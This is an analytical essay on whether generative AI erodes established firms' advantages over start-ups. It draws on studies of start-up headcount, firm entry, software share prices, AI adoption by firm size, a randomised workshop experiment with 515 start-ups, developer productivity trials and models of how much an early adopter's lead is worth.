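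AI-native start-ups can have fewer engineers than ordinary ones even though engineers make up a greater share of their staff. If an ordinary start-up has 100 employees, 40 of them engineers, its AI-native counterpart would have 75 employees, about 34 of them engineers. Its employees may also be harder to hire. According to The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds*, AI-native firms tend to recruit senior people with elite degrees who live in Silicon Valley. Such people are expensive and large firms want them too, so a team that is 25% smaller probably saves less than 25% of the payroll.

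The comparison does not show that AI made these firms smaller, because founders choose whether to build a company around AI, and those who do may have preferred small teams anyway. Only an experiment, such as the one on 515 start-ups in *Mapping AI into Production*, fully avoids this problem.

Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, come closer to showing cause and effect by following the same firms over time. They studied 94,789 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021, with 11 employees on average. They used the jobs each start-up's staff held just before ChatGPT's release to estimate its exposure, meaning the share of its work that generative AI could do. More and less exposed start-ups had followed similar paths until the release, but within two quarters the more exposed ones were losing staff.

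Full exposure was associated with about 8% lower employment, but few start-ups, if any, come close to it. At the median exposure of about 41%, the decline was 3.1%. Nine out of ten start-ups had an exposure of 50% or less. By the same estimate, a start-up at 50% lost only about 2% more of its staff than one at 25%, which is a fifth of one job in a firm of 11 people.

Among fully exposed start-ups, employment fell by about 19% if a founder had a computer science degree and by 5% if none did. This fits the earlier suggestion that firms can gain very different amounts from the same tools. Most of the reduction came from people leaving, mainly junior staff and those who carried out work rather than directing it.

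Established firms cut staff less than start-ups did. Gupta and colleagues repeated the analysis for 464,877 American firms of all ages and found that full exposure was associated with a 12% fall in employment at firms up to five years old and a rise of about 1% at firms over 25 years old. Among these older firms, those with more than 1,000 employees cut about 3% of their staff. The incumbents' lead in headcount over young firms therefore grew slightly, but whether their advantage grew depends on what the smaller teams produced.

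### What the smaller teams produced

Gupta and colleagues measured output by counting changes to the code that start-ups keep on GitHub and by checking whether a start-up's sales placed it in the top fifth of the sample. The table gives their estimates for full exposure and applies them to the median start-up.

| Change after ChatGPT, compared with an unexposed start-up | Median exposure | Full exposure |
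|---|---|---|
| Employment | 3.1% lower | 7.5% lower |
| Code contributions | 22% higher | 64% higher |
| Chance of sales in the top fifth (17.7% before) | 1.8 points higher | 4.4 points higher |
| Chance of raising venture capital in a given quarter (7.9% before) | 0.7 points higher | 1.7 points higher |

The figure for code is very uncertain. Its margin of error runs from a 7% fall to a 190% rise, and only a fifth of the start-ups could be matched to a GitHub account. It also counts contributions rather than measuring their value. A coding assistant makes code quicker to write, so the count would rise even if customers got nothing from the extra code.

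Sales are better evidence than code because customers paid for the product. The effect on sales is statistically firmer than the effect on code, but it is modest for a typical start-up, and Gupta and colleagues found sales records for fewer than half of the sample.

These gains are relative to other start-ups. Start-ups whose staff write a lot of code gained more than those whose staff do not, but incumbents with many programmers may have gained as much. If they did, the start-ups gained no advantage over those incumbents.

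### More new firms

If AI lowers the fixed cost of entry, more firms should enter the markets where it is most useful. Gupta and colleagues tested this by dividing the United States into 8,665 markets, each one industry in one state. After ChatGPT's release, markets with above-median exposure to AI had 6% more start-ups founded per quarter than the rest, relative to earlier trends. The total number of active start-ups rose by only about 1%, because each quarter's new firms are few compared with those already there. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, reported 7% for active start-ups. The new firms were about 7% smaller, and total employment in start-ups hardly changed.

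Venture capital firms that had invested mainly in exposed markets made about 8% more first investments, each about 12% smaller. Investors had responded similarly when cloud computing made start-ups cheaper to launch.

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, found a larger effect, with 20% more start-ups founded in industries highly exposed to generative AI than in less exposed ones. They measured exposure by the tasks people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude for, and counted firms using official and commercial records that cover all kinds of business. Gupta and colleagues counted only firms listed in databases of venture investment, so the two figures cover different sets of firms. Bena and colleagues also found more new firms in regions with little venture capital. Some of the new firms used AI to do familiar work more cheaply, while a growing share sold products that could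 not have existed without it and that may not compete with anything established firms sell.

The Cournot model from the case for erosion gives a rough estimate of how far entry costs would have to fall to produce these numbers. In that model, the number of firms grows with the square root of the factor by which entry costs fall. In a market with many firms, a 6% increase in their number implies that entry costs fell by about 11%, and a 20% increase implies a fall of about 31%. Both are much smaller than the 16-fold fall in the earlier example. The true fall may be larger, since comparing more and less exposed markets misses any reduction that reached all of them. But the model also predicts a small effect if engineering has become much cheaper while finding customers has not.

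The largest body of data comes from China. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, used records of more than 12 million firms registered between 2021 and 2024 and divided the country into 166,156 hexagonal cells of about five square kilometres each. They counted a cell as rich in AI skills if anyone there had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019, and 10,183 cells qualified. After ChatGPT's release, these cells gained about five more new firms per quarter than other cells in the same city. In total, that is about 51,000 extra firms a quarter, or 6% of all new registrations. ChatGPT was not officially available in mainland China, but people found ways to use it, and Chinese companies soon released similar models.

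Small firms accounted for the whole increase. In cells with AI patents, about eight more small firms and about three fewer large ones entered per quarter. "Small" here means a registered capital below one million yuan, or roughly $140,000, regardless of the number of employees. The fall in large-firm entry therefore means that fewer founders registered a large amount of capital. Founding teams shrank by only an estimated one executive for every 60 or so new firms.

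The total of 51,000 depends heavily on a few cells with very high counts. When Cai and colleagues limited the influence of extreme values, the estimate fell to between 2.5 and 3.7 firms per cell, or about 26,000 to 38,000 a quarter.

Timing is a bigger problem because China lifted its strict COVID restrictions in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. Catering and entertainment were among the industries where entry rose. Comparing cells within one city removes anything that affected the whole city equally, but the end of restrictions may have helped busy commercial districts most, and AI patents also cluster there. However, when Cai and colleagues repeated the analysis using patents in other fields, which also cluster in busy and inventive districts, the effect largely disappeared. This makes AI skills a more likely explanation, although registration records do not show whether any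 of the new firms used AI.

### Survival, profit and market share

An increase in start-ups may not increase the number of firms that last. Suppose 100 firms used to enter a market each year and 50 of them survived for five years. If 106 now enter and the survival rate falls from 50% to 47%, about 50 will still survive. Cheap entry could easily lower the survival rate, because it attracts people with weaker ideas and gives each new firm more competitors.

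In *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, Kim and Kang studied more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where developers present new products and visitors vote for them. Launches rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, especially by people working alone, but teams continued to dominate the top ranks. Votes don't measure sales, but if AI had made extra people unnecessary, solo founders should have won a larger share of the top places as they became more numerous.

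In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) shows that the value investors put on a firm can also be very different from its profit. In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, when its sales were about $2 billion a month. Peterson calculated that OpenAI would need sales of $1.32 trillion a year in ten years' time to justify that price, if investors require a return of 15% a year and the company eventually keeps 25% of its revenue as cash. With a required return of 10% and a cash margin of 40%, $347 billion a year would be enough.

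Most of the value in such a calculation lies far in the future. A quarter of $1.32 trillion is $330 billion of cash a year. If that sum then grew by 2% a year for ever, it would be worth

$330 billion × 1.02 / (0.15 − 0.02) = about $2.6 trillion

in the tenth year. At a return of 15%, money due in ten years is worth about a quarter of that amount today, or $640 billion. Three quarters of OpenAI's valuation would thus depend on cash it receives after the tenth year.

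Valuations of the much smaller firms in Kim and Koning's study also rest on hopes of future profit. If investors were more optimistic about anything built around AI, an AI-native firm with 75 employees could be worth as much as an ordinary one with 100 without producing as much. Investors also often buy preferred shares, which carry protections that other shares lack. Peterson notes that headline valuations can be too high because they apply the price of preferred shares to every share.

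The number of firms is also a poor measure of market share. Cai and colleagues suggest that generative AI may reduce concentration, but registrations don't measure concentration. If a city's largest retailer has 30% of sales and 100 new shops open with 0.01% each, the new shops together have 1%. The retailer would lose at most one percentage point to them, even if they doubled the number of shops in the city.

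These studies also don't cover the latest tools. The Chinese data end in 2024, and Gupta and colleagues' data on new firms end in February 2025. Kim and Koning's start-ups had all raised their first money by the end of 2024. The studies describe an economy with chatbots and early coding assistants, before agents could work alone for days. In 2025, a reader commented on the forum post *Generative AI is not causing YCombinator companies to grow* that models good enough to affect a company's value might have existed for only about six months. Small effects in these studies therefore don't rule out larger ones since.

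### Software shares fell by a third and recovered

Share prices cover the period these studies miss. The S&P 500 software and services index, which tracks the largest listed American companies in the industry, reached a record on 28 October 2025 and had fallen more than 33% by 10 April 2026. Carew and McGee (2026), in *Momentum, leveraged trading keep software stocks on roller coaster*, report that selling accelerated after Anthropic released a product in January 2026 that some fund managers feared would make many of these companies' products obsolete. Traders called the episode the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent over the internet. They worried that those customers would use AI to build their own software instead.

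Such a fall can happen before a company loses a single customer. A standard formula values a company at

annual profit / (required return − expected growth)

If investors require a 10% return and expect profit to grow 5% a year, a company is worth 20 times its annual profit. If they lower their growth forecast to 2.5%, it is worth 13.3 times its profit, or a third less, even though this year's profit is the same.

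The index had recovered by the autumn. On 6 October it was up 5% for the year and at its highest level since November 2025, according to *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026). Profits had turned out better than investors feared. Second-quarter earnings were on course to grow by 24.4%, compared with the 16.4% analysts had expected at the start of July. Forecasts of earnings growth for all of 2026 rose from 13.8% in March to 20.6% in October.

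AI even increased demand for some incumbents' products. Security shares fell in February, but by October the share prices of CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks were more than double their level at the start of the year, because companies were spending heavily on security as AI spread.

The recovery is weaker evidence than the earnings behind it. Many traders buy whatever is rising and sell whatever is falling, and some use funds that double the daily movement of a share, so both the fall and the rebound probably went further than the news justified. The index also contains only the largest companies, and Microsoft, the biggest of them, rose 29% in eight trading days after its July results. It does not measure how smaller software companies have done.

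Investors are still worried about what comes next. In early December, Salesforce's shares fell sharply after it reported a strong quarter but gave a disappointing forecast (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*). Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Jose that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres may provide enough computing power to make AI coding a greater threat to traditional software firms.

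### Growing profits and lost customers

Large software companies' profits grew quickly in 2026, which suggests that their advantage has not collapsed, but they could still be slowly losing market share. For example, a company with 20% of a market ends the year with 19.1% if its sales grow by 10% while the market grows by 15%.

Customer retention would show the loss sooner, but software companies often report it in a form that can hide the loss. Net revenue retention is this year's revenue from last year's customers, divided by last year's revenue from the same customers. Suppose a company has 100 customers who each pay $1 million. Ten leave, and the company raises the price for the other 90 by 12%. Revenue from the original customers is now $100.8 million, so net revenue retention is about 101%, even though only 90% of customers stayed. The share of customers who stayed is the relevant measure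 of erosion.

The good results are consistent with surveys showing that some customers build their own tools. If every team in the Retool survey bought 50 tools, and the 35% that had built a replacement each dropped one, vendors as a group would have lost only 0.7% of those subscriptions. Vendors of simple workflow tools could therefore be in serious trouble while the industry's total sales barely changed. Rebecca Wettemann of the research firm Valoir told Jose that the feared collapse "didn't happen anywhere near as fast" as some people on Wall Street had expected, so it could still be happening slowly.

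### Copilot, Cursor and the laboratories' own tools

Kahn recounts how Cursor, a start-up, took the lead in AI coding assistants from Microsoft's Copilot and then lost it to Claude Code. Copilot had come out in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and Microsoft had its own engineers, a model from OpenAI and a website that millions of programmers already used.

The first change of leader, in coding assistants, supports the view that AI erodes the advantage of a large staff. Cursor, which Cai and colleagues name among the start-ups that grew rapidly with very few staff, took the lead from Microsoft, even though Microsoft had more engineers and better distribution. However, programmers may be unusually willing to switch, because they can try a new assistant in an afternoon without moving their code. It is much harder for a hospital to replace its records system.

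Claude Code overtook Cursor. Its maker had far more money than an ordinary start-up and also sold models to other makers of coding tools. Suppose a programmer's monthly use costs an AI lab $40 in computing, and the lab charges a start-up $100 for the same use. The start-up must charge its customer more than $100 to make a profit, while the lab can sell its own assistant for $80 and still make $40. The start-up can't close this gap by becoming more productive, because the gap comes from what each company pays to use the model.

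The laboratory makes $60 on each programmer it serves through the start-up but only $40 on each one it serves directly at $80, so undercutting the start-up raises its profit only if it wins enough additional programmers. The start-up can also switch to another laboratory, use an open model or train its own. Competition among model suppliers therefore protects firms like Cursor more than their engineering does.

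No established software company has matched the laboratories' sales growth. According to Peterson, Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $5 billion in August 2025, $14 billion in February 2026 and above $47 billion in May. These figures cover all its products, so they do not show how much revenue came from coding tools or at whose expense. Anthropic still had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, though later reports describe improved earnings.

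An established firm that can buy a claim on its rivals' income can make up for some of the business it loses to them. Microsoft, for example, has lost less than Copilot's setbacks suggest. Under an agreement amended in April 2026, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. When a programmer leaves Copilot for OpenAI's coding tool, Microsoft loses a customer but may still receive part of what that customer spends.

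The laboratories' position is not secure either. Peterson cites reports that Anthropic has committed to spending at least $518 billion on infrastructure over about a decade, and must pay most of it whether or not customers use the capacity. Many of its large customers reportedly have no long-term contracts, so they could leave for a better coding tool as easily as programmers left Copilot.

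## Which firms adopt AI first and turn it into results

When every firm can rent the same AI tool, a firm gains a lead only if its rivals start using it later or use it less well. Large firms adopt AI more often than small ones, but it is less clear that they get more out of it.

### Adoption by firm size

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the average of six surveys up to the release of 22 October. On average, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 33.5% of those with 100 to 249, 27.9% of those with 50 to 99 and 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. In August, about a fifth of the smallest firms used it, according to Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*. Figures from before November 2025 are much lower but not directly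 comparable, because the Bureau used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services and now asks about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Firms that use AI are larger on average than those that don't. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, estimates that 18% of firms used AI last winter and that these firms employed 32% of workers.

Other measures give higher figures. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September, but the figure comes from customers of Ramp, a corporate card issuer, who are not typical of all businesses. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, with higher use at younger firms. Entrants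 are usually small and young, so their age makes them more likely to use AI but their size makes them less likely to.

The average small firm is also a poor guide to software start-ups, because it is more likely to be a restaurant or a builder. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* that 45% of firms in the information sector, which includes software companies, used AI in March. No other broad sector had a higher share.

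In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) matched OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for organisations, with the finances of US public companies. The median adopter had revenue of $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, compared with $210 million and 424 for the median non-adopter. Companies in the top 5% by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely than the rest to adopt in a given year, and those in the top 5% of their own industry were 11.3 points more likely. The true gaps are probably wider, because the data include all non-adopters but only a random sample of adopters, to protect OpenAI's commercial information.

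However, larger adopters used the product less per employee. Active users sent about as many messages at large companies as at small ones, but a smaller share of employees at large companies used the product at all. The estimates imply that the share of employees who used it weekly was about eight percentage points lower at a company with ten times as many employees. Adoption rates may therefore exaggerate the lead of the largest companies, because a company that buys licences for everyone counts as an adopter even if most of its staff never open the program.

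How much a company uses AI after adopting it also matters. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise produced rose sevenfold. The amount it produced for companies that already had it in June rose nearly fourfold, which accounts for about half of the total growth.

OpenAI employs three of the five authors and paid the other two as contractors. The data cover a single product, so a company that uses only Anthropic's Claude counts as a non-adopter. The data also leave out small private companies, which include nearly all entrants. The results therefore show that very large public companies adopt sooner than smaller public ones, but they don't show that incumbents adopt sooner than start-ups.

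Public companies that had spent more per employee on sales, administration and research by 2021 were also more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, which fits the idea that AI is worth more to firms with complementary assets. But outside technology and other research-heavy sectors, the link between adoption and spending on sales and administration was too weak to distinguish from chance.

### Profits may dip before they rise

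Yu and colleagues measured AI use at the companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest companies listed in America. They had an AI model read what each company wrote about AI in its annual report to the securities regulator, where false statements are illegal. The model then rated each company from 1 (no use) to 5 (AI embedded across the business). In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5. Another 10% scored 4, which means they used AI in production and expected financial results from it. Two thirds of the companies scoring 4 or 5 were in technology.

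Outside technology, companies' net profit margins were 2.7 percentage points lower while they were piloting AI than when they had none. Among companies that had embedded AI across the business, margins were 12.6 points higher. Economists call this pattern a J-curve. A company first pays for data systems, training and reorganisation, and the savings come later. Imas adds in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that measured productivity often falls at first because statistics do not count the reorganisation as output.

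The evidence for the J-curve is weak. The rise depends on only 19 companies, and the dip is no longer statistically clear when Yu and colleagues compare companies within the same sector and year. Also, profitable companies may adopt more AI because they can afford it. Yu and colleagues found no link between AI adoption and revenue per employee.

If the dip is real, a company with sales of $10 billion would lose 2.7 points of margin, or $270 million a year, which it can usually afford. A medium-sized company with thin profits may not be able to afford the same drop in margin. A start-up that has worked with AI from its first day has little to reorganise and may avoid the dip.

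Technology companies with more employees had gone further with AI than those with fewer. Yu and colleagues think this is mainly because larger companies adopt AI early, since they have more data, more money, and more sales over which to spread the cost. They do not think AI made the companies grow.

Surveys of executives differ on whether AI has raised productivity. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives in that survey used AI for only 1.5 hours a week. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found gains in labour productivity in a survey of nearly 750 American executives, with the largest gains in finance and highly skilled services. Many smaller firms in that survey were only beginning to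 invest in AI.

### Start-ups with the same tools and different results

Firms with the same AI tools can get very different results, as an experiment by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning (2026) shows. In *Mapping AI into Production*, they studied 515 start-ups in a three-month programme run by the business school INSEAD. The start-ups had a median team of four (Nielsen, *Redesigning Workflows for AI*). Just over half had already launched a product, and about a third had revenue (Buteau, *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*). Every start-up received about $25,000 worth of computing credits and software, and a three-hour technical class each week.

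Kim, Kim and Koning randomly split 515 start-ups into two groups. The only difference between the groups was the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. In one group, 260 start-ups covered standard topics, such as identifying the ideal customer and testing an idea cheaply. The other 255 studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI, with diagrams of the work before and after.

One of those companies was FazeShift, which automates collecting customers' payments. This usually takes eight steps, with clerks copying data between spreadsheets, accounting software, bank websites and email. Using AI only to write the emails faster would leave the clerks still copying data, so FazeShift automated the whole sequence and left people to deal with exceptions. Another company, Ryz Labs, has several AI tools build the same product idea in different ways at once, then improves the best version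 while a user is trying it. A third, Ranger, began by testing software for customers by hand, then automated the steps it learned were routine. This let it put off raising money.

| Outcome | Start-ups shown how others had reorganised, compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| AI uses found | 8.8 instead of 6.1, or 44% more |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Launching a product | 4.7 percentage points likelier |
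| Winning paying customers | 11 points likelier, or 18% |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as much |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less, or about $220,000 |
| Staff sought | no difference |

Nearly all the extra tasks were internal, such as building the product or a financial model. These start-ups did no more selling and met no more investors than the others. Founders with technical backgrounds gained no more than other founders, and start-ups that started ahead gained no more than those that started behind. Kim, Kim and Koning conclude that the main obstacle was finding out where AI could help, which they call the mapping problem.

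### How far the revenue result can be trusted

The revenue figure is the most striking and probably the least precise. The gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so a few successful start-ups strongly influenced the total. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one start-up whose revenue went from zero to $40,000 during the programme. If, for example, the start-ups in the standard workshops had earned $2,000 each on average, the other 255 would have needed an extra $459,000 in total to earn 1.9 times as much. About a dozen start-ups like that one could have earned all of it. If a few of them had ended up in the standard workshops by chance, the ratio would have been much lower.

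The effect on winning customers is easier to judge because each start-up counts only once. An increase of 11 percentage points, or 18%, implies that about 61% of one group won paying customers, compared with 72% of the other. With groups of this size, the margin of error is roughly eight points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 3 to 19 points. By the same rough calculation, the difference in product launches could be due to chance. Allowing for each start-up's starting position would make both estimates more precise.

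Kim, Kim and Koning also estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. This estimate divides the same revenue gain among the 2.7 extra uses (a 26% increase compounded 2.7 times multiplies revenue by about 1.9), so it is not separate evidence that revenue rose. It also assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by increasing AI use, and not, for example, by giving founders better ideas for products.

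Founders reported their own progress each week. Two independent reviewers checked every AI use the founders listed and flagged repeats, according to thinkingaides in *The Mapping Problem*. Even so, founders who had spent weeks studying uses of AI may have been better at noticing and listing their own. The figure for outside capital is the amount founders said they wanted, not what they raised. Some may have named a smaller amount because the workshop had shown them Ranger delaying its search for investors, whether or not they needed less money.

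The experiment did not measure the quality of the work. thinkingaides points to a start-up that used an AI agent as its clinical trials specialist and warns that the agent could misread official guidance without an expert to check it. Such a mistake might go unnoticed during a ten-week study.

The result may also differ at other firms. A company with separate departments for design, engineering, security and sales cannot change how it works over a weekend, as a team of four can. An established company might gain less from the same workshops because it could not act on them, or more because it has more inefficient work to replace. The experiment compared start-ups only with one another, so it does not show that start-ups gain more from AI than incumbents do.

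This supports the earlier suggestion that firms with the same subscriptions can have very different productivity. But the useful knowledge took only an hour a week to teach, so rivals may be able to acquire it easily too.

Some managers may also know where AI could help and still not use it there. Buteau's *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test* describes a study by Colaiacovo and Koning of 199 founders of North American technology start-ups. The founders' willingness to delegate work to AI varied widely, even among heavy users.

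### Knowledge that a firm builds with AI

General lessons about AI spread easily, but a firm can also use AI to build up knowledge that is useful mainly to itself, which Babina, He and Jiang (2026) call organisation capital in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*. For example, KPMG's AI assistant draws on records that its competitors cannot buy.

Babina, He and Jiang measured AI investment at US public companies by the share of employees with AI skills. Long (2026) reports their main figures for 2018 to 2024 in *Fact of the Week*. Companies whose share of AI workers grew faster by one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies typically differ, saw sales per worker grow by 6.2 percentage points more over the six years. Their total factor productivity, which also takes account of capital, grew by 7.5 points more. Both gains amount to roughly one extra point a year. There was no such link in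 the previous decade.

Babina, He and Jiang judged from job descriptions that 58% of AI jobs build organisation capital, compared with 31% of other jobs. The productivity gains came from the AI jobs that build it. Long reports that earlier productivity trends, acquisitions, offshoring and the pandemic do not explain the result. The result is still a correlation, and well-managed companies may hire more AI specialists and also grow faster for other reasons.

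Babina explains that the gains build up over several years, which would reward firms that start early. But the gains are especially strong at companies that began with less organisation capital. Chatterji and colleagues found more AI adoption at firms that had spent more on sales and administration in the past, which they use as a measure of organisational capability. The companies most likely to adopt AI may therefore gain the least from each further investment.

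AI could also weaken the protection that such knowledge gives. IESE, a Spanish business school, argues that AI may increase how much knowledge people can write down and spread between companies, which would narrow the gap between mature firms and entrants. For example, a start-up might ask a general model how to run a warehouse instead of learning from years of mistakes, though it would still lack knowledge of a particular incumbent's customers.

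Babina, He and Jiang found a productivity gain from AI. Yu and colleagues did not, but they studied only the largest companies and measured AI use from annual reports. Babina, He and Jiang measured it by counting specialist jobs, so their result, like Babina's earlier one, may not apply to firms that only rent coding agents.

### How much faster developers work

Software developers were among the first to use AI heavily, but researchers still cannot say precisely how much faster it makes them. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 real tasks, some with AI and some without. Concepta's *The Production Gap* (2026) reports that the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but they actually took 19% longer with AI.

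METR has since marked that result as out of date. In February 2026 it published a new estimate, quoted in Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling*, for developers who had returned for a later trial. AI reduced the time they needed by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. This equals a 22% gain in tasks per hour, with a range from an 8% loss to a 61% gain. METR calls the new data an unreliable signal, but thinks developers are probably faster with AI than they were in early 2025.

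Trials of this kind become harder to run as AI improves. Developers who rely on AI may avoid submitting tasks they might have to do without it, and those could be the tasks where AI saves the most time. The February estimate also predates the models of late 2026, which can complete much longer tasks.

Companies' own data can make the productivity gains from AI look too large. In *AI Revolution, Meet the Credibility Revolution*, geekway found that engineers who took up AI were already completing significantly more code changes before the tools arrived, so comparing them with their colleagues would credit AI with a difference that already existed. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of productivity. In *How to Tell Whether AI Tooling Actually Made Your Team Faster*, Monn cites data from more than 400 companies in which the developer-reported share rose from 27.4% to 51.9%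 in one quarter of 2026. The companies' output may have risen much less.

Incumbents own most of the old code, so they would be at a disadvantage if AI helped more with new code. Suppose AI raises output by 22%, as in METR's estimate, at an incumbent with 2,000 engineers, and triples it at an entrant with 20 engineers and a new product. The incumbent would then produce about 10 times as much as the entrant, down from 25 times.

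AI coding tools may help less with mature code than with new code. Concepta, a software vendor, argues that a tool that speeds up routine coding can slow work on a mature code base, where hidden business rules and links to other systems matter more. An engineer who has worked on the same code for years may also fix a fault faster than they could explain it to an AI agent.

The measurements do not establish how large the difference is, or that it will last. METR's first trial used mature projects that the developers knew well, which may help explain why AI slowed them down. If the returning developers were still working on similar projects, the later estimate suggests that better tools have removed much of that problem. O'Toole's three days of work with agents on the database rqlite also suggest this, because the agents greatly sped up long-postponed work on an old code base. If a new product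 succeeds, its code base will also become old.

### What a firm needs for a lead

An incumbent or an entrant can gain a lead by getting a better model before its rivals do. When a supplier releases a model to everyone at once, no customer has this advantage. But the supplier can use the model while still testing it, and the OECD has warned that suppliers may offer their most capable models only to selected firms. A supplier can also have safety reasons to limit access, because a model that finds security flaws for a software company could also find them for an attacker.

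Even a short period of restricted access could matter. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a firm whose model is three months ahead can give it tasks about 1.8 times as long. Suppliers are likely to favour established firms when choosing who gets early access, because these firms have a record that the supplier can check and staff to meet its security requirements. A specialist start-up could still qualify. Early access would also give little advantage in work that the generally available models already do well.

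The experiment with 515 start-ups suggests that knowing where AI helps can give a firm a lead even without better tools. An established firm has more work that AI might help with and can pay people to look for uses. But its employees may each see only part of a process and miss the chance to automate all of it, while a founder with a team of four sees every step.

The firm must then be able to change how it works, which is usually easier for an entrant. If FazeShift's method makes a clerk's job unnecessary, an incumbent has to retrain or dismiss the clerk, move old records and keep serving its customers in the meantime, while an entrant can avoid creating the job. An incumbent can avoid part of this problem by setting up a small, separate team for a new product, but the team will still need the rest of the company to use existing customers' data.

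Finally, the firm has to test and approve what its agents produce. Monn argues that AI has reduced the work of writing code but not of reading it. Suppose a team writes 50 changes a week and can review 60. If AI lets it write 250 but it can still review only 60, its output rises by 20% instead of 400%. A team that could review 150 would triple its output with the same agents.

Large firms often require more approvals before releasing a software change, because a fault could affect millions of customers. But a mature product may have thousands of automated tests, which AI agents can run to check their own changes. A start-up can release a change within an hour, though a hospital or bank that buys from it may insist on checks as slow as the incumbent's.

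Better use of AI is more likely to give a firm an advantage over rivals of similar size than to help an entrant with 20 engineers catch up with an incumbent that has 2,000. If the start-ups' 1.9-fold difference in revenue also applied to software output, and only the entrant benefited, the incumbent would still produce 13 times as much.

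## How long an early adopter's lead lasts

An early adopter's lead is the extra profit or market share a firm has because it used a technology before its rivals did. The lead depends on how long rivals take to catch up (the imitation lag) and on what the firm gains before they do. A lead of a few months is worth little in itself, but customers who arrive during those months may stay for years.

### What a lead is worth

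Suppose a lead brings in extra profit of D a year for T years. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so investors discount it at a rate of r a year. The lead is then worth

D × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

If D is $10 million and r is 10%, a four-month lead is worth $3.3 million, a one-year lead $9.5 million and a three-year lead $25.9 million. A permanent lead would be worth $100 million.

This formula assumes that the extra profit stops on the day rivals catch up. If customers are slow to switch, it fades gradually instead. With a fade rate of f a year, the profit that arrives after the lead has ended is worth

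D × e^(−rT) / (r + f)

At a fade rate of 20%, this tail is worth about $30 million after a one-year lead, or three times the value of the lead. At 50%, it is worth $15 million.

The large tail depends on customers arriving quickly and leaving slowly. Shapiro (2012) points out in *Competition and Innovation* that an innovator can win few sales when customers have strong brand preferences or high switching costs. The same preferences and switching costs that would help a firm keep its new customers also discourage its rivals' customers from switching to it.

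To see how much this matters, suppose customers come over as slowly as they leave. The extra profit then climbs towards $10 million a year but closes only 20% of the remaining gap each year. After one year it has reached $1.8 million, and from then on it fades. With s for the speed at which customers move in either direction, the lead and its tail together are worth

D × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r × s / (r + s)

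With s at 20%, a one-year lead is worth $6.3 million. It is worth nearly $40 million, including the tail, if the firm gets its customers at once and loses them slowly. An entrant therefore gains most from being early where buyers have not yet chosen a supplier, for example in software for a task nobody had automated before. In an established market, switching costs give the incumbent time to copy the entrant before many customers leave.

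Studies of company profits give some idea of how fast a tail fades. Paul Geroski and Alexis Jacquemin found in 1988 that at large British, French and German firms, roughly 40% to 50% of an unusually high profit carried over to the next year. If 45% carries over, the fade rate in the formula is about 80%, and the tail after a one-year lead is worth $10 million instead of $30 million. Dennis Mueller's *Profits in the Long Run* (1986) followed about 600 large American manufacturers from 1950 to 1972. Differences in their profits narrowed, but firms that started with high profits still tended to earn more than average at the end. Much of a company's excess profit seems to disappear within a few years, while some lasts for decades. These figures describe whole companies, mostly manufacturers, so they are only a rough guide to the tail after a single lead in software.

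### Who has more to gain from moving first

Economists disagree about whether an incumbent or an entrant has the stronger motive to be first. Arrow (1962) argued in *Allocation of Resources for Invention* that a monopolist gains less from a new technology because part of the profit only replaces what it already earns. Economists now call this the replacement effect.

Suppose a software service costs $60 a year per customer to provide, and at a yearly price of p dollars it attracts (100 − p) million customers. A monopolist would charge $80, serve 20 million customers and earn $400 million a year. A new way of running the service then cuts the cost to $40, but only one firm can use it. If that firm is the monopolist, it would charge $70, serve 30 million customers and earn $900 million a year, a gain of $500 million.

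Suppose many firms competing in this market had already pushed the price down to the cost of $60. The only firm with the new method could charge just under $60, serve 40 million customers and earn $800 million. It made no profit before, so the whole $800 million would be a gain.

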